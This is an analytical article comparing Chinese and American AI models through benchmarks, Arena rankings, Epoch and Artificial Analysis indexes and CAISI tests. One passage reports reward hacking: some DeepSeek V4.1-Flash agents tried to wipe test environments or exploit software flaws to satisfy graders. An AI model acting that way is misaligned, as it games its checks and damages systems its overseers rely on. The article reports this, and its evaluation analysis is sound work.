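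Other developers' models also show that index scores are only loosely related to model size. Willison (2026) was astonished that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, one point behind the official V4-Pro, which is about sixty times larger. Some of the small model's score may come from larger models, if Alibaba trained it on their outputs. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a better comparison because it has the same base model as GLM-5.2. It scored 60, seven points more than GLM-5.2 and level with Kimi K3, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3. Z.ai caught up with K3 through the kind of refinement that Moonshot had warned open developers not to rely on.

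### How a model learns from agent tasks

Reinforcement learning for agents takes place in environments. An environment consists of a task, a workspace with tools, and a way of grading the result. One might contain a program with a bug, a terminal, and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. Training on it goes roughly as follows:

1. The model attempts the repair several times. In each attempt it reads files, edits code and runs commands until it decides that it has finished.
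2. The grader runs the tests and gives each attempt a score.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the choices made in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

DeepSeek used an algorithm of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization, for the V4 models. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a constant supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and the tasks have to get harder as the model improves.

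For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in this way, each for a domain such as mathematics or coding, and then merged them. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes how the merged model generated its own answers and DeepSeek trained it to bring them closer to what the relevant specialist would have produced.

The July gains may have come from changes to DeepSeek's data pipeline. The company's report on its next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), says that post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes were in that pipeline. DeepSeek built automated systems to generate tasks and environments, then steadily increased the number of tasks and attempts. It may well have begun this work with the V4 updates, though it hasn't said so.

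Alibaba has published a curve that tracks such an increase over the course of reinforcement learning. Qwen3.8-Max's score rose from 0.474 to 0.725, according to The Decoder's report on the model's launch (2026). The vertical axis is Alibaba's own index, which combines more than ten benchmarks, some of them internal. A score of 0.725 doesn't necessarily mean the model solved 72.5% of the tasks, and no other developer has a score on the same scale. The horizontal axis shows the number of training environments together with the computing power used. The score peaked at around 4,000 environments and then dipped slightly.

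The curve shows that reinforcement learning improved the model's score on this index by about half without adding parameters. It can't show how much the environments and computing power each contributed, because both increased together. The dip also doesn't prove that 4,000 environments are enough, since the later environments may have been less useful or the difference may be noise.

Alibaba varied the environments by task length, from a single job to several days' work; by workspace complexity, from one file to nested folders; and by harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. Variety matters because a model trained on a thousand versions of one puzzle mostly learns that puzzle. Many of Alibaba's tasks had no simple right answer. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the reward system ran code where it could, judged text and images against written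 criteria, and sent other agents to inspect the results.

### Limits of the comparison

DeepSeek ran the coding tests on its retrained models in its own harness, at the maximum reasoning effort. The notes in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) specify these settings for the new model but give none for the preview. If DeepSeek tested the preview under other conditions, some of the gain could come from the harness. Alibaba, by comparison, reported similar scores for Qwen3.8-Max across five harnesses. The DeepSWE result deserves particular caution because the preview's score of 7.3 is surprisingly low for a model that scored 61.8 on Terminal-Bench. The preview may have failed partly because it handled the test's format badly. Artificial Analysis doesn't include DeepSWE in its index, so the retest did not check the largest reported gain.

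Results at maximum effort also make the model look better than it is in everyday use. Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. V4-Flash-0731 drew a mangled bicycle at the default effort setting and a much better picture at high effort.

Scores on the two DSBench tests rose by 29 to 36 points, but the tests are internal, so nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat them. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, since scores on the seven public tests also rose by an average of about 24 points for both model sizes. The comparison with American models is less reliable. DeepSeek's July table gave Claude Opus 4.8 a Cybergym score of 83.1, but the August table gives that score to Claude Fable 5 and lists Opus 4.8 at 78.3. DeepSeek may have put a number in the wrong column in July, which would have made the retrained Flash look further behind Opus 4.8 than it was.

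It is harder to tell how far the gains extend beyond tasks a program can check. This kind of training works best where success is easy to verify, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. DeepSeek encountered this problem with V4.1-Flash, when some agents tried to wipe their test environments or exploit newly found software flaws.

Some evidence suggests that the skills do transfer. On GDPval-AA, which uses work tasks from finance, law, healthcare and other professions, V4-Flash-0731 scored 1,559, up from 1,189. These are Elo ratings, calculated from head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 370 points normally means winning about nine comparisons in ten. The judges are other AI models, and professionals might be less impressed by the improvement. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7 The Agent Frontier* claims more broadly that all evaluations of Alibaba's previous flagship used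 environments absent from training.

The clearest weakness is in specialist knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* acknowledges that the model still trails much larger ones on scientific agent tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model also had a new architecture and new pre-training, so its other results are weak evidence of what post-training alone achieved.

The size of the July gain also depends on how little agent training the April previews had received, since the first large round of training on a new kind of task probably brings the easiest improvements. In October, DeepSeek retrained V4.1-Flash without changing its architecture. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) reports improvements in reasoning, coding, agent tasks and visual understanding, but vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* describes the release as a minor update.

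## Developers' own tests and public votes

DeepSeek's tables were most useful for comparing a model with its own earlier version. Alibaba and Moonshot AI published tables that compare their models with American ones. Such comparisons are harder to make fairly, because the developer chooses the tests and often takes its rivals' scores from other sources.

### Alibaba's table

When Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, it ranked the model just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but gave no benchmark results, according to The Decoder. Alibaba published results in August. Qwen's model card lists 31 scores for Qwen3.8-Max beside those of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The card leaves out Kimi K3, although Moonshot AI had published K3's results for many of the same tests. The selection below adds K3's scores from the later of Moonshot's two tables.

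| Test (score out of 100) | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 86.6 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 67.7 | – | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 56.6 | 67.5 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| PaperBench (reproducing research) | 93.0 | – | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
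| JobBench (professional tasks) | 53.4 | 54.3 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (tool use) | 72.5 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.6 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 94.1 |

Across the full list, Qwen3.8-Max beats Opus 4.8 on 20 of 31 scores. It beats Fable 5 on 7 of the 26 for which Fable has a result, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 of 28. These results put it ahead of Opus 4.8, well behind Fable 5 and about level with Sol, so they don't really support the July claim of second place. K3 also seems to be ahead of it, with the higher result on nine of the eleven scores that appear in both companies' tables. Qwen3.8-Max leads only on Humanity's Last Exam, by 0.1 points without tools and 0.2 with them.

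The footnotes make some of the comparisons less reliable. For Terminal-Bench, Alibaba ran its own model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and used the best published scores for rival models. It lists Fable 5 at 84.6, behind Qwen3.8-Max, but Moonshot's later table lists Fable 5 at 88.0, which would put it ahead. For SWE-bench Pro, Alibaba corrected faulty tasks and retested every model on the corrected set. This was probably fairer, but the scores no longer match those published elsewhere. Qwen3.8-Max had the highest score on PaperBench, but Alibaba ran the test in a mode that grades a model's code without checking whether it reproduces the paper's results. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the grading.

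Alibaba also designed five of the tests itself, but this matters less because Qwen3.8-Max trails both Claude models on the two that cover general software engineering.

The gains from Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's previous flagship, to Qwen3.8-Max were uneven, like those from DeepSeek's retraining. The DeepSWE score rose from 21.6 to 56.6, while the GPQA Diamond score rose from 92.4 to 92.6.

### Moonshot's 35 scores

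Moonshot AI published a table of 35 scores when it launched K3, and a count of K3's wins soon became a popular summary of the model. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and these counts match Moonshot's table. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that K3 had the best score on about seven tests and that Fable 5 had the best score on more tests than any other model.

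Six of K3's twelve wins over Fable 5 are by one point or less, while its losses are typically by four or five points. Its two largest wins, on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Marathon, are also the least certain. K3's lead on Terminal-Bench shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.3 when Fable 5's later score is used. On SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35.

When Fable 5 refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Moonshot AI later disclosed that this happened on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks and may have lowered Fable's score. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, the same thing happened on 13 of 80 tasks, and Fable refused one more. The scores may well represent what a customer would get from Fable 5, but they understate what the underlying model can do.

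Some of K3's own scores changed within days. Its score on Toolathlon-Verified rose from 73.2 to 76.5, and its score on APEX-Agents, another test of agent work, rose from 37.6 to 41.0. Both changes moved K3 past Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With the later figures, the same count would be 32, 21 and 12, so a difference of one or two wins means very little.

### Long runs without supervision

Most benchmark tasks take a model minutes or hours. Alibaba also set Qwen3.8-Max to work for days at a time and published several of the results.

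In the longest run, the model built a command-line tool called oh-my-cli. Over 16 days, it turned users' requests into entries on a public task list, assigned the tasks to itself, wrote the code and tested it. When a test failed, it went back to the task. The Decoder reports that by 30 July it had made 265 commits (saved sets of changes) and 127 proposals to merge changes into the main version. People supplied requests and feedback but wrote none of the code. These figures show that the model kept going for 16 days without getting stuck, but they don't measure the quality of the tool. Alibaba gave no result for another model or a human team on the same project. The full record is public, according to GMI Cloud's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), so other programmers can judge the code.

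The research replication had a clearer measure of success. Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max a paper on choosing training examples for reasoning models and some GPUs, but no starter code. In about 125 hours, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tried 18 ideas of its own, the best of which beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a mathematics test.

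The replication is more convincing than the improvement. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a gain of 2.7 points is less than one extra correct answer on average. The best of 18 attempts also tends to look better than it is, because choosing the top score favours lucky results. A second test on different questions would have helped show whether the new method was better.

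For the chip task, Qwen3.8-Max had to design a circuit for cryptographic calculations, using as few logic gates as possible. It started with empty templates and used open-source tools to simulate the circuit and lay it out. Each version had to give exact results for numbers of 4, 6, 8 and 16 bits. Over about 500 steps, the design shrank from 8,298 gates to 678, and the chip's area fell by 81%.

Most of that reduction came early, at step 22, when the model replaced a large divider with a small circuit that divides by repeated subtraction, removing 6,288 gates, according to GMI Cloud. Later steps merged modules and shared parts between them, and the model was still finding savings near the end. Since it began with empty templates, the 8,298-gate design was presumably its own first working version. The twelvefold reduction therefore depends on how wasteful that version was, and Alibaba gave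 no expert's design for comparison. The circuit is also tiny by practical standards, since real RSA encryption uses numbers of 2,048 bits or more.

Alibaba also entered the model in a contest to identify customers' intent from their messages and product screenshots. Within 24 hours and 45 submissions, its accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.853, ahead of 458 of 526 human teams. Alibaba describes this as outperforming the human participants, though 68 teams did better.

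The simulated online shop gave the most useful comparison, because other models took the same test. Each model starts with 100,000 yuan and runs several stores for a year. It buys stock, bargains with suppliers, 152 of whom are fraudsters, sets prices and handles returns, while typhoons and shortages disrupt trade. Fixed rules determine what customers buy and which offers suppliers accept. A language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words, so persuasive wording gives no advantage.

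Qwen3.8-Max finished with 416,252 yuan. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a paper that Alibaba's researchers published later in the month of the launch, shows that this was first only among open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 1,431,425 yuan, more than three times as much. On launch day, the iFeng reporter 于 (2026) had written in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* that Qwen3.8-Max's result was first place. The Qwen model, which the paper identifies as the July preview, improved the most over the year, getting lower prices as it reordered from suppliers.

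Long simulations can also reveal weaknesses that a single total doesn't show. Sol made the most money but ranked 16th of 18 models at avoiding fraud. *E-Commerce Bench* reports that each model played the year five times and that four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. In two runs, GPT-5.5 was bankrupt by day 17, before any sales revenue had reached its account.

Moonshot published similar demonstrations for K3. In one 48-hour run, the model designed a chip to run a very small language model. In simulation, the chip generated over 8,700 tokens a second. In another demonstration, K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of relationships from astrophysics, work that Moonshot estimates would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks.

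Moonshot's best-designed demonstration was a contest in optimising GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Each model had the same workspace and up to 24 hours to complete four tasks. K3 performed about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Faster kernels make an AI developer's experiments cheaper, and Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel work late in the model's development. scaling01 also places K3 alongside Fable 5 on KernelBench, a separate test of the same skill.

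### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena is a website that ranks models by public vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it as Chatbot Arena. A user enters a request, two anonymous models respond, and the user picks the better response. Arena had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models by September 2025, according to Contrary Research.

In the front-end coding version, two models each write a web page or small application, and the site runs the results side by side. When this version opened, Willison pointed out in *WebDev Arena* that it actually tested one popular set of web-building tools.

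Arena then gives every model a score using the Bradley-Terry model, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains. The difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes, which lets Arena compare models that have rarely been paired. Suppose no user has ever compared models A and C, but A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of winning.

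On its launch day, K3 became the first Chinese model to rank first in front-end code. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reported scores of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th. By the formula, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means it should win about 57% of votes between the two. Axios reported that K3 tied with Sol in the general text ranking and placed ahead of the standard version of Opus 4.8.

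On 3 August, Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth in text, second in vision and fourth in front-end code. Its front-end score of 1,668 was 37 points below the first-placed model, the best configuration of Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). With that gap, voters would still prefer Qwen's page about 45% of the time.

TechNode reports that Alibaba told customers a retrained version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, took first place in September with a score of 1,691. The leading Claude configuration had a higher score, 1,705, in early August, so either Arena's scores had shifted or that configuration was no longer listed. Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable, because each new vote or model can change all of them.

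Developers have less control over these votes than over their own tests, since users write the requests and don't know which model they are judging. But users judge front-end work by what they can see, so an attractive page can win even if its code is insecure or hard to maintain. Errors can affect the vote because Arena shows users the faulty applications too, but a fault that appears only after a week of use won't.

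Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from leading American ones. A model can't reach first place merely by matching the others, but a vote on web pages can't show how K3 acquired its other skills.

### The case against the scores, and for them

scaling01's main objection to Moonshot's table is the choice of tests. Of the 35 scores, 12 are for vision, 12 for agent work, 8 for coding and only 3 for reasoning and knowledge. There are no dedicated tests of cybersecurity, biology or very long inputs, and little serious mathematics. Five tests also count twice, once with tools and once without, and four of those five are vision tests. A model that was strong in vision and agent work but weak elsewhere could therefore win most of the comparisons. scaling01 concludes that the table can't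 show K3 to be better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but accepts that K3's coding is comparable to that of the leading American models.

Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum reasoning effort in every test. The scores it measured or quoted for K3's main rivals were at maximum effort too, so this does not obviously favour K3 in the ranking. But the table doesn't show how many tokens each model used, and K3's scores could fall more than its rivals' at a lower effort setting.

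The harnesses also differed. Moonshot ran K3 in its own Kimi Code for some tests and in Claude Code for others, and mostly ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's Codex. The choice of harness probably made little difference to K3's scores. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE in Kimi Code and 67.3 in an independent harness, and it did slightly better on Moonshot's in-house coding test in Claude Code than in Kimi Code.

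It is harder to rule out that developers train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. They no longer need to train on the actual questions. Short, popular tasks that are easy to check make good training material and good tests, so a model can improve on them without improving as much on messier work. Moonshot acknowledges a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and both Fable 5 and Sol. It also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and may become unstable if a user switches to it partway through another model's session. A benchmark that scores only the finished task can easily miss these faults.

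The tests now cover much of what people pay these models to do. K3's later table includes legal research, corporate finance, banking, spreadsheets and operating a computer. A developer can prepare a model for any one of these, but it is hard for a model to do well on all of them unless it is generally capable.

Ten of the scores in the later table come entirely from outside organisations, including the testing firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. K3 beats Opus 4.8 on all ten, GPT-5.6 Sol on seven and Fable 5 on three. The order is the same as in Moonshot's original table, and K3 does at least as well against Opus 4.8 and Sol as it did there. However, Moonshot chose which outside results to include.

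The later table also fills some of the gaps that scaling01 identified. K3 scored 74.7 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, which is the best score of the six models listed. It scored 23.4 on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, behind Sol at 32.3 and Fable 5 at 28.6. Moonshot still included no dedicated cybersecurity test, and outside testers found K3 well behind the leading American models in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics.

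## How many months behind: the independent indexes

Independent indexes score every model by the same method, which avoids the main weakness of developers' own tables. Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI each publish one, and a US government agency makes similar measurements. Analysts convert the scores into months behind the leading models. At launch, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind the American leaders on Artificial Analysis' index and about five months behind on Epoch's. By December, K3's successor was about three months behind on another Artificial Analysis scale, but the American leaders' lead in points had grown.

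### Two kinds of gap

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level, and it can be calculated from scores and release dates alone. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level, which has to be forecast. As scaling01 points out, people usually mean the backward-looking gap when they talk about a gap.

Even the backward-looking gap has no single value, because developers release models in steps. Suppose two countries release these models:

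| Date | Leaders' score | Followers' score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 50 | |
| 1 February | | 35 |
| 1 April | 60 | |
| 1 May | | 38 |
| 1 July | 70 | |
| 1 August | | 56 |

The August model scores 56, between the leaders' January model at 50 and their April model at 60, so it is between four and seven months behind. If the leaders progressed steadily between January and April, they reached 56 in late February, and the gap is 5.2 months.

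Fitting a straight line to each country's scores gives a longer gap. The trailing country's two weak earlier models pull its line down to 53.5 on 1 August, a level the leading country's line passed about six months before. This method is less sensitive to one lucky release, but it is slow to reflect a real breakthrough.

The same lines give the forward-looking gap. The followers' line rises by 3.5 points a month and reaches 70 in late December, 5.7 months after the leaders did. The two gaps are similar here because the lines are nearly parallel. If the followers were improving more slowly than the leaders, the forward-looking gap would be longer.

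A different index might give more weight to coding, so that the August model scores 62 while the leaders' scores stay the same. The August model would then fall between the April and July models, only one to four months behind, even though none of the models had changed.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so an estimate made on launch day gives the smallest gap.

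### What the two indexes measure

Artificial Analysis chooses the ten tests in its Intelligence Index and their weights. By scaling01's count in July, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index. These skills improved most when DeepSeek retrained its models, so the index probably shows recent Chinese progress at its most favourable. scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness well and accepts that its rankings closely match users' experience, but doesn't consider it a measure of general capability.

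K3 scored 57 at launch, third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that K3's score had risen to 60 by mid-August and fallen to 44 by late October. K3 itself had not changed. The rise followed a switch of grading models in August, and the October version of the index included Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead of the easier version 2.1.

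The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The formula for the expected score is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Suppose two benchmarks have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.2 and the other 0.05. A model with a capability of 155 should score 73% on the steep one and 56% on the shallow one. Steep benchmarks separate similar models well but saturate quickly, as Epoch AI explains, while shallow ones remain useful over a wider range.

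A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the available results. Nobody has to choose weights by hand, and a model doesn't need a result on every benchmark. Success on a hard test also counts for more than success on an easy one. The drawback is that the method assumes one number can describe a model. A model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at mathematics gets a score in between, which may predict neither result well.

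Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score can change when Epoch adds results and refits the model. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, had 159.4 in the data for an Epoch analysis in the spring and 161.7 in September. According to Epoch, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

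### The July estimate

scaling01, an analyst also known as Lisan al Gaib, applied both indexes to K3 shortly after its launch.

| Backward-looking gap on 16 July | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Interpolating between them | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Fitted trends | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| What the trends predict | Chinese models overtake in late 2027 | Chinese models do not catch up |

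K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic had launched those models 49 and 37 days earlier, respectively. scaling01 modeled the trends with S-shaped curves because the index can't exceed 100.

Epoch had not yet published an ECI for K3, so scaling01 first estimated one from the Artificial Analysis score. Scores on the two indexes usually rise together, but not in a straight line, because each extra point is harder to gain near the top of a scale that ends at 100. scaling01 corrected for this by replacing each score p, written as a fraction, with its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). On the logit scale, going from 90 to 95 counts for about as much as going from 50 to 68. The correction reduced the average error by 37%, and the estimate for K3 was 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0.

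Then Epoch's first test results for K3 appeared, including a weak one in advanced mathematics. From these and some of Moonshot's own scores, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations on 7 April. Anthropic reports capability on its own version of the ECI, so scaling01 converted the Mythos score to about 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the Mythos release. Moonshot's trend line reaches it in 8.6 months and Z.ai's in 8.8.

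The eleven months are much longer than the six-month trend gap partly because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. On Epoch's trend line, the leading score reaches 161 only in mid-May, about five weeks after Anthropic released the model. Most of the remaining difference is because the Chinese line rises more slowly than the American one.

### Testing the estimate against official scores

K3's official ECI is 157.3 in Epoch AI's data from 1 September, almost two points above the preliminary figure. The American scores rose as well, and K3 is still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range for the gap is still 4.4 to 5.3 months. If every other score had stayed the same, K3's increase would have narrowed the gap by about six weeks.

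The same data make it possible to calculate the gap for other Chinese models on their launch days:

| Model (2026) | Launch | ECI | Neighbouring models, months | Interpolated, months | Against Epoch's trend line, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro preview | 24 April | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
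| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | 156.4 | 5.0–5.9 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2–8.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Qwen3.8-Max was about a month further behind the American frontier than K3 was, partly because Alibaba launched it eighteen days later. Retraining raised V4-Pro's score by six points, but the frontier also advanced, so DeepSeek narrowed its gap by only a little more than a month.

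The best Chinese model was K2.6 in April, Qwen3.7-Max in May and K3 in July. By interpolation, they were 6.0, 5.8 and 4.9 months behind. The leading Chinese developers were therefore catching up slowly through the spring and summer, with no sudden jump when K3 arrived. thezvi similarly notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. This weakens the objection that scaling01's use of trends would hide a breakthrough, since there was none on the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, K3 scored well above the earlier trend.

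The measurement error is larger than these differences. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7, which the trend line reached 7.3 months before K3's launch, to 159.7, which it reached 3.1 months before. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because a change in the benchmarks tends to move K3 and American models with similar scores together, but a one-month difference between two Chinese models could easily be noise.

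The forecasts depend on assumptions that are harder to defend. scaling01 found that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview in the data and by 18 without it, so a single model with an estimated score raised the slope by more than a third. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, would also add six weeks to every forward-looking gap.

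The two indexes also led to contradictory forecasts from the same releases. Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but no Chinese developer would catch up on the ECI. Both forecasts extend fitted trend lines, and a small difference in slope determines whether the lines ever cross, so neither is very reliable.

### Epoch's longer averages

An average over a longer period avoids relying on one launch. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date when the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag reached its fourteen-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

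That analysis ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the September 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 is the first Chinese model to pass o3. It was released in late January 2026, more than nine months after o3.

Epoch AI reported that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all the leading open models were Chinese, so this roughly measures how far China was behind, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3.7-Max.

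The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch refitted the ECI many times, each time on a random resample of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model beat it in at least 5% of the refits. Under a stricter rule, where the open model's main score must be higher, the average lag rises to six months.

Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, which would take seven months to close at 14 points a year. The same models over the same five months were four, six or seven months behind, depending on the definition. The stricter figure of six is the one to compare with the interpolated gaps in the table above.

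K3's gap on launch day was 4.9 months, about a month shorter than K2.6's on its own launch day. This comparison is fairer than one with the six-month average, which includes the weeks between releases, when the gap grows.

Epoch expects its method to understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, probably because open-model developers train more heavily for public benchmarks. American companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

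### The US government's measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that the preview of DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and similar to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of two months, with V4-Pro close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

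CAISI also uses item response theory, but it works with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope. The chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts the results to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

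The tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with equal weight for each field. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, and was within five points on two more. It was behind by 14 to 17 points on the other three:

| Benchmark (% solved) | V4-Pro preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
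| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree largely because of these three tests, none of which DeepSeek had reported. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not select them to make V4-Pro look bad. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so it is hard for developers to train for them.

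There are still reasonable objections to the method. Outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The cybersecurity result accounts for a fifth of the total weight, yet CAISI ran V4-Pro on only a subset of the tasks and estimated the rest of its score statistically. The mathematics tests have the same weight but hardly separate the models, all of which scored at least 90%. CAISI also ran every model in the same simple harness with a token limit. This treats the models equally but may keep some from scoring as well as they could, and CAISI acknowledges that the setup probably makes its scores on the SWE-bench Verified coding test lower than those of other evaluators.

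Epoch's data don't support the suspicion that CAISI, an American agency, exaggerated the American lead. On the ECI, the V4-Pro preview scored 149.2, just below GPT-5 at 150, and was 8.5 to 10.4 months behind the frontier. CAISI's estimate of eight months is near the low end of that range. But Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored almost two points higher than V4-Pro and was only six months behind. CAISI's estimate therefore fits DeepSeek's model better than it fits the best Chinese model of the time.

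CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable. The agency found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which implied a gap of no more than two months. As with V4-Pro, PortBench showed the largest difference between public and private tests. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. But it beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

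CAISI made some choices that helped GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Other choices helped the American models, which CAISI tested with some safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but ordinary customers get the version with safeguards.

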